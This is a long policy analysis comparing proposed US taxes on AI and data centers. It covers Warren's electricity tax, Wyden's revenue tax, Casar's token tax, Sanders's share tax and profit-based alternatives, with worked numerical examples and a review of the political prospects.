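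New supply takes longer, though. If the plant opened four years after the data center, other customers would lose $292 million in the meantime, unless the data center agreed to shut down when power was scarce. Congress could tax the data center from the first day and give the money to those customers until the plant opened.

The tax and the grid charges also differ if the data center fails. A site that closed after three years would stop using electricity and owe no more tax, but the utility would still have a substation to pay for. A minimum bill and an exit fee would make the company keep paying for it, if the utility had required enough collateral.

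Congress could impose both the grid charges and the tax without adding much to a data center's costs. Epoch AI's figures imply that a site of this size costs a little over $4 billion a year, including its servers. Paying for the substation, the new supply and the tax would add $76 million, or just under 2%.

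## Other ways to tax the gains from AI

Grid charges can protect ratepayers, but they don't give families a share of what companies earn from AI. Warren's electricity tax would, and it would be fair if the companies that used the most power also earned the most.

Often they aren't. Suppose two companies each run a 100 MW data center at 80% of capacity and spend $850 million a year on it, including servers, which is roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply. One sells a popular AI service and takes in $1.2 billion. The other rents out computing in a crowded market and takes in $870 million. (The revenues are invented.)

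| Tax | AI service, $350 million profit | Computing rental, $20 million profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1¢ per kWh | $7 million (2% of profit) | $7 million (35%) |
| 2% of revenue | $24 million (7%) | $17.4 million (87%) |
| 7 points on the corporate tax rate | $24.5 million (7%) | $1.4 million (7%) |

The electricity tax takes little of the first company's profit but a third of the second's. A tax on revenue takes even more of the second company's profit, and only the profit tax depends on how much each company gains.

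An electricity tax also misses companies that profit from AI without running data centers. Nvidia makes its money selling chips, and the buyers pay for the power to run them. An insurer that replaces half its claims staff with an AI service may gain a great deal while its own power bill stays the same.

Still, one big advantage of taxing electricity is that a meter records it, so a company can't move it to a low-tax country on paper, as it often can with profit. Profit taxes also collect nothing from unprofitable companies. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The data centers they use would still owe an electricity tax.

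### Revenue

Senator Wyden wants to tax data center operators' gross receipts, which are their revenue before they deduct any costs, at a "low single-digit rate". At a hypothetical 2%, an operator with $1 billion in revenue would owe $20 million.

He published the plan in August 2026 as the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. It defines a data center in nearly the same words as Salinas's bill but adds exemptions that hers lacks. Internet infrastructure would be exempt, and so would small local operators that didn't sell to a hyperscaler. A company's own IT department would also be exempt if it was small and the company sold no cloud or AI services. A bank would therefore probably owe nothing on its own servers, whether it kept them in a separate building or on two floors of its headquarters.

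A revenue tax has an obvious gap. When Google runs its search engine in its own data center, nobody pays the data center anything, so there is no revenue to tax. Wyden's answer is a deemed minimum, which estimates what the site would have charged an outside customer:

1. Take a portion of the cost of the site's buildings and equipment.
2. Add the year's expenses, such as rent, wages and electricity.
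3. Add a profit markup typical of the technology industry.
4. Tax either this total or the site's actual revenue, whichever is larger.

Suppose a site cost $4 billion to build and equip, and the rules count a fifth of that each year. With $150 million of yearly expenses and a 20% markup, its deemed revenue would be $1.14 billion, and a 2% tax on that would be $22.8 million. If the company took in only $300 million from outside customers and used the rest of the site itself, a 2% tax on actual revenue would be $6 million.

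The deemed minimum would apply only to the biggest companies, and the white paper suggests two thresholds. The first covers companies with more than $25 billion of data center assets, valued at original cost. The second applies to customers that spend at least $2 billion a year on data center services, and covers any site where such a customer uses more than half the services. Without the second threshold, a hyperscaler could rent from a friendly company at an artificially low price. Companies below both thresholds would still owe the tax, but only on their actual revenue.

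Older data centers would get some relief, because Wyden dates the current boom to the end of 2023. For all but the largest companies, the tax on a site would fall by the percentage of its assets that entered service before 2024. In the paper's example, a site with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would owe 20% less. The relief would shrink as operators replaced old servers. Virginia's tax policy does roughly the opposite by favoring new sites.

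A revenue tax would target AI better than an electricity tax, because AI servers cost much more than ordinary ones. If a 1,000 MW AI site, using Epoch AI's cost figures, took in 10% more than it spent, a 2% revenue tax would come to about $187 million a year. The site uses about 7.1 billion kWh a year, so an electricity tax would have to be about 2.6 cents per kWh to collect the same amount. A site full of older, cheaper servers would take in less revenue per kWh, so it would owe less revenue tax per kWh.

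Lautz and colleagues illustrate the weakness listed in the table above by calculating that a 4% tax on revenue can take 40%, or even 200%, of a company's profit, depending on its expenses. Those figures correspond to profit margins of 10% and 2%. The deemed minimum could make this worse, because it assumes a normal technology industry profit even in a year when the company loses money.

Other critics worry about consumers. Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative group, called the plan an "internet tax", according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. The label is partly fair, because the tax would cover data centers that run email and video as well as AI.

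Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October. The tax would pay for assistance to workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), whereas the August paper had left the use of the money open for comment. The draft also adds research tax credits to the tax breaks that data centers would lose. Those already included bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it enters service, and benefits for investing in low-income areas known as opportunity zones.

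Real estate investment trusts own property and mostly avoid corporate tax by paying out their income to shareholders. In August, Wyden wanted to end a tax break for these trusts on all rent from new data centers. The draft would end it only for certain privately held trusts, according to Real Estate Roundtable's *Democrats Outline Tax Policy Agenda Following Midterm Elections*. Publicly traded trusts such as Equinix and Digital Realty would presumably keep it.

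The announcement doesn't give the tax rate. It names Warren as a co-sponsor of the companion bill but not as a sponsor of the data center tax. The companion bill would raise minimum standards for unemployment benefits, create an allowance for jobseekers (including gig workers) and pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. By co-sponsoring it, Warren is taking a step toward the uses she has listed for AI tax revenue.

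Foreign data centers are a problem for Wyden's proposal, as they are for Warren's. His August paper left them for later, though it covered data centers in space. If an operator claimed that its satellite was foreign, American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. Congress could probably require the same of customers of a data center in Finland, since a payment to a foreign company is much easier to trace than the electricity behind a particular AI service.

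### AI output

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) on 6 August. The bill would tax tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes. Almazora explains that large developers would pay tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their product revenue, whichever is greater. If a developer's subscribers paid $1 billion but used tokens worth $1.5 billion, the developer would owe tax on the $1.5 billion.

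Taxing the value of tokens makes more sense than taxing their number. A flat tax per token would be highest, relative to price, for the cheapest models, and a developer could reduce it by redesigning its model to fit more text into each token.

The tax rate would rise with the unemployment rate. Leddy reports that the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would support jobs in areas such as childcare, housing construction and scientific research. This is quite close to the jobs guarantee on Warren's list.

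Linking the rate to unemployment makes the tax a kind of insurance, because it would raise the most money when the most people needed work. But the rate would rise whether or not AI had caused the unemployment. In a recession caused by a banking crisis, for example, AI companies would face a tax increase just as their customers were cutting back. And if AI made a few companies enormously rich without raising unemployment, the rate would stay low, which wouldn't serve Warren's aim of sharing the gains well.

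Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel raise a broader objection in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center. They note that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike, and that its cost can spread through the economy because so many businesses use AI to make other things. A tax based on sales also misses companies that run AI on their own servers. An employer could download a free model, replace a department with it and never buy a token. An electricity tax would reach that employer if its servers were in a large enough data center.

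### Ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has proposed taxing AI companies in shares instead of cash. His June bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), would impose a one-time tax on any company with at least $200 million in annual AI-related receipts. According to Almazora, the tax would equal 50% of the company, and a new public fund would hold the shares.

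Suppose a company has 1 billion shares worth $100 each. It could pay the tax by issuing another 1 billion shares to the fund. The company would spend no cash and still be worth $100 billion, but its existing shareholders would own only $50 billion of it. If it later paid out 2% of its value in dividends each year, the fund would receive $1 billion of that, about a third of what a one-cent electricity tax would raise from all the country's data centers.

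Of these taxes, Sanders's best matches how people get rich from AI. Investors in an unprofitable AI company gain because they expect profits later, and the public would gain with them. The loss would fall directly on shareholders, many of them pension funds, so it is also clear who would pay. Sanders's bill would distribute money to Americans directly or in whatever way Congress chose, so it at least allows the payments to families that Warren hinted at.

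The size of the tax is its main problem. A company would owe nothing until its AI receipts reached $200 million, and then it would owe half of itself. As Almazora describes it, the tax would apply even to a retailer with $50 billion in other sales, which would have a strong reason to shut down its AI business before the tax applied. Investors in new AI companies might also doubt that Congress would impose the tax only once. And the government would own half of an industry it has to regulate, a much bigger version of the conflict of interest that Yancey sees in Virginia's reliance on data center taxes.

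### Profit and wealth

In her op-ed, Warren mainly argued for taxes unrelated to electricity. She wants higher tax rates on corporate profits and capital gains, a stronger minimum tax on corporations, and a wealth tax.

Raising the corporate tax rate would bring in less than one might expect if companies can deduct most of their profit. Ramzanali cites calculations by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, which found that Alphabet paid an effective federal rate of 7.9%, Meta 3.6%, Microsoft 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%, against an official rate of 21%. Suppose a company reports $10 billion in profit to its shareholders but only $1 billion to the IRS. Raising the rate from 21% to 28% would cost it another $70 million, while a true minimum tax of 15% on the profit it reports to shareholders would bring its total tax to $1.5 billion. One reason to want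 a stronger minimum tax is that the existing 15% one lets companies subtract depreciation as quickly as the regular tax does.

Investors pay capital gains tax only when they sell. If a founder's shares rise in value from $1 billion to $11 billion, the founder owes nothing on the increase until the shares are sold. If the founder dies first, the heirs inherit the shares as though they had bought them for $11 billion, and nobody ever pays income tax on the $10 billion gain. A hypothetical 2% wealth tax would collect $220 million a year from the founder even if the founder sold nothing, but the IRS would have to value the shares every year, which is difficult if the company has never sold any to the public.

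Gordon and Patel also favor taxing income from capital more heavily. They draw on a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, who modeled how AI might affect the federal debt. The debt is now 101% of annual economic output and is on course for 175% by 2056. AI lowered the projected debt in every scenario, but only to about 126% in the best one. AI reduced it most when it moved income from workers to owners, and the debt would have ended up below today's level if the government had taxed that income at ordinary rates.

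They conclude that an AI tax would be too small to fix the debt and might mislead people into thinking the debt was fixed. That's true of a tax that raises $3 billion a year, but Warren never offered hers as a solution to the debt. Their case for taxing capital instead is a good argument for the rest of her package.

### Whether the tax code favors machines over workers

Warren argues that the tax code gives companies breaks for buying technology and charges them payroll taxes for hiring people. To test this, suppose a profitable company spends $100,000 on either wages or servers. If it spends the money on wages, it also owes 7.65% of that amount in payroll taxes for Social Security and Medicare. It can deduct both the wages and the payroll taxes from its profit, and each dollar it deducts saves 21 cents in income tax.

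Tax deductions reduce what the servers cost the company, with or without bonus depreciation. With it, the company deducts the full $100,000 at once. Without it, the table uses an assumed deduction of $20,000 a year for five years and discounts later tax savings by 5% a year, because money is worth less when it comes later.

| | Wages | Servers, deducted at once | Servers, deducted over five years |
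|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,650 | None | None |
| Income tax saved | $22,607 | $21,000 | $19,093 |
| Cost after tax | $85,044 | $79,000 | $80,907 |

The servers are about $6,000 cheaper, and the payroll tax accounts for the whole difference. Bonus depreciation is worth about $1,900 to the company, but it only lets the company deduct servers as quickly as it already deducts wages. Warren is right that payroll taxes favor machines, but mostly wrong to count bonus depreciation as a second advantage.

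She could reply that the comparison understates the tax advantage of buying servers. Wages pay for work done this year, while a server bought today will earn money for several years, so deducting its full price at once gives the company its tax savings before the income arrives. If the company also borrows to buy the servers, it can usually deduct the interest too, and the two deductions together can amount to a subsidy.

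Leddy reports that ITEP wants slower depreciation, which it thinks would put AI and automation on a "roughly neutral footing relative to labor". In the example, slower depreciation would close a little under a third of the gap. Lowering the employer's payroll tax would address the cause directly, but Congress would have to find other money for Social Security and Medicare.

An electricity tax would also narrow the gap, but only slightly. At Foxconn's prices, a tax of one cent per kWh on $100,000 of AI servers would come to about $1,350 over five years, or about $1,070 after the income tax deduction. To close the gap, Congress would need to set a rate of around 5.7 cents, which would create a serious risk of companies building data centers abroad.

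### Warren's September letters

On 27 September 2026, Warren and two other Democratic senators, Tina Smith of Minnesota and Jeff Merkley of Oregon, wrote to the chief executives of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. They asked how much each company had deducted for AI and data centers under the Republican tax law of July 2025, and how it had lobbied before the law passed. The law made 100% bonus depreciation permanent. The deduction covers property that entered service after 19 January 2025, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*.

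Meta is the most striking case. Almazora reports that the company paid $2.8 billion in federal income tax for 2025, down from $9.6 billion the year before, on roughly the same profit. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion, mostly for data centers and other AI projects.

Much of that drop may be a delay. A hypothetical company that bought $40 billion of servers could deduct all of it in the first year, instead of $8 billion a year for five years. Its tax would be $6.7 billion lower in the first year, about the size of Meta's drop, and $1.7 billion higher in each of the next four. However, a company that buys more servers every year gets new deductions to replace the ones it has used up, so it can keep putting off the tax as long as its purchases keep growing. Even if it eventually pays in full, the delay works like an interest-free loan from the government.

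Research credits, by contrast, reduce a company's tax bill directly and permanently. Warren joined Wyden and five other senators in questioning Meta about using billions of dollars in research credits for data center construction, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Ranking Member's News*. Companies can also claim these credits for researchers' wages, so the credits don't inherently favor machines. But if Meta can claim them for ordinary construction, the public is subsidizing buildings through a credit meant for research.

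The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced on 21 July, would take bonus depreciation away from AI data centers. It defines an AI data center as one that devotes at least 20% of its use to AI, but Lautz and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how to measure that share. Sites with a high rating for environmental design would keep the tax break, however much money they made. This fits Warner's aim in *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) to stop subsidizing projects that push their costs onto communities, but it does much less for Warren's aim of sharing the gains.

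The bill would also raise money only temporarily. Lautz and colleagues expect it to raise $6.9 billion in 2027 and between $6 billion and $7 billion a year through 2030. Revenue would then shrink, and from 2034 the government would collect slightly less than it would have without the bill, because companies would by then be taking the deductions they had to postpone. A one-cent electricity tax would start at about $3 billion a year and grow with the industry. However, Warner's bill would make data centers report their electricity and water use, and the IRS would need the electricity figures to collect Warren's tax.

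Ending tax breaks for data centers appeals to some people who oppose new taxes. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote in August that the obvious place to start was "nixing all the subsidies", and predicted that companies would build the data centers anyway. The Real Estate Roundtable complained in its *Roundtable Weekly* that Wyden is singling out data centers. That complaint is fair on bonus depreciation, since factory owners get the same deduction, but Virginia's sales tax exemption is a special favor to data centers.

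### Comparing the options

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, suggests judging AI taxes by their simplicity, efficiency, fairness, durability and revenue potential. It expects no single policy to earn an "A+" on all five.

The electricity tax is the simplest of these to collect. Wyden's tax would require the IRS to estimate revenue that nobody received, and Casar's would require it to value tokens that developers gave away. Sanders's tax is simpler than it looks in one respect, because the IRS could collect half of a company's shares without valuing the company, which it would have to do to tax the owners' wealth.

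An efficient tax raises money without discouraging useful activity. Taxes on electricity, revenue and tokens all make each additional unit of AI more expensive, although one cent per kWh is too small to have much effect. Gordon and Patel note that a tax on windfall profits, meaning profits beyond what a company needed to justify its investment, wouldn't discourage AI use. But they consider windfalls hard to capture and think substantial revenue could be years away.

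Taxes on profit, wealth and ownership are fairer than an electricity tax because they depend on how much someone has gained. Taxes on profit and wealth are also more durable, since they would work just as well if AI companies stopped using tokens or halved their electricity use. Gordon and Patel warn that a tax on the computing power used to train models would shrink as training became more efficient. The electricity tax has a similar weakness, but for now AI use is growing faster than efficiency. Sanders's one-time tax would miss companies that grew large after it was collected.

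Taxes on profit could also raise far more than a tax on electricity. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Recovering a tenth of that would bring in $7.5 billion, more than twice what a one-cent electricity tax would raise this year.

The ranking still depends on what the tax is for. Gordon and Patel want lawmakers to decide on the purpose first, then ask whether a tax can achieve it. They also point out that any tax on AI itself will raise little money if it sharply reduces AI use. Warren wants the money and wants the US to stay competitive, so her priority is revenue rather than slowing AI. Casar's aim is less clear. His co-sponsor Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described the bill as taxing AI "especially when" it leads to job cuts, which makes the tax sound partly like a deterrent.

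### Political support

Public opinion of data centers has worsened quickly. Almazora reports that in a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2026, 50% of American adults thought data centers had a mostly negative effect on home energy costs, up from 38% in January. The share who saw harm to the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%, and the share who saw harm to the environment rose from 39% to 54%.

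Polls that Ramzanali cites asked about taxes, which Pew did not, and found support for them. In one, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states favored new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another, by the progressive group Working Families Power, 69% of working-class voters favored taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. Advocates commissioned some of this polling, and people often favor a tax on others until they hear that it might raise the prices they pay themselves.

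Some AI companies have also asked for higher taxes. OpenAI has called for taxing AI use to strengthen safety nets, according to an InvestmentNews headline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that the extreme inequality he expects from AI would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He told the world's billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of that policy, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Neither OpenAI nor Amodei was endorsing Warren's electricity tax in these statements, and an unprofitable company can easily support higher taxes on profit because it wouldn't currently owe them.

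The case for an urgent tax weakened a little in May, when OpenAI's Sam Altman said the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told Roll Call that the worst predictions hadn't come true, and that Congress should stick to reforms that would be sound with or without an AI upheaval. His advice is a stronger argument against Casar's tax than against Warren's, because AI companies can make large profits without causing mass unemployment.

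After calling a tax on AI companies "not bad," Hawley said in the same article that Congress should look for other ways to make them work for the public good. He has since made his own proposal on how the tax code treats data centers, according to the Real Estate Roundtable. He is still unusual among Republicans in Congress, and Democrats haven't settled on a plan either. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI when Wyden published his in August.

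Democrats won the House and the Senate in November's midterm elections. OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026) reports that Wyden is poised to chair the Senate Finance Committee. Warren is the leading contender to chair the Banking Committee, which doesn't write tax laws. The bills from Casar, Sanders, Warner and Salinas will expire on 3 January.

No AI tax is likely to become law before January 2029 without Trump's support, because he can veto it and Democrats would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Grid charges have also advanced further in Congress than taxes have. The House passed its ratepayer bill with only three votes against, but neither chamber has voted on any of these taxes.

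Wyden's tax is the most likely to get a hearing, because he will set the committee's agenda. *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress* (Elmer, 2026) describes Wyden's priorities as affordability for families and more oversight of corporations, and a data center tax could serve either. His bill could also come to include Warren's idea, since Public Citizen has urged him to add an energy tax to his revenue tax, partly so that the money could reduce household power bills.
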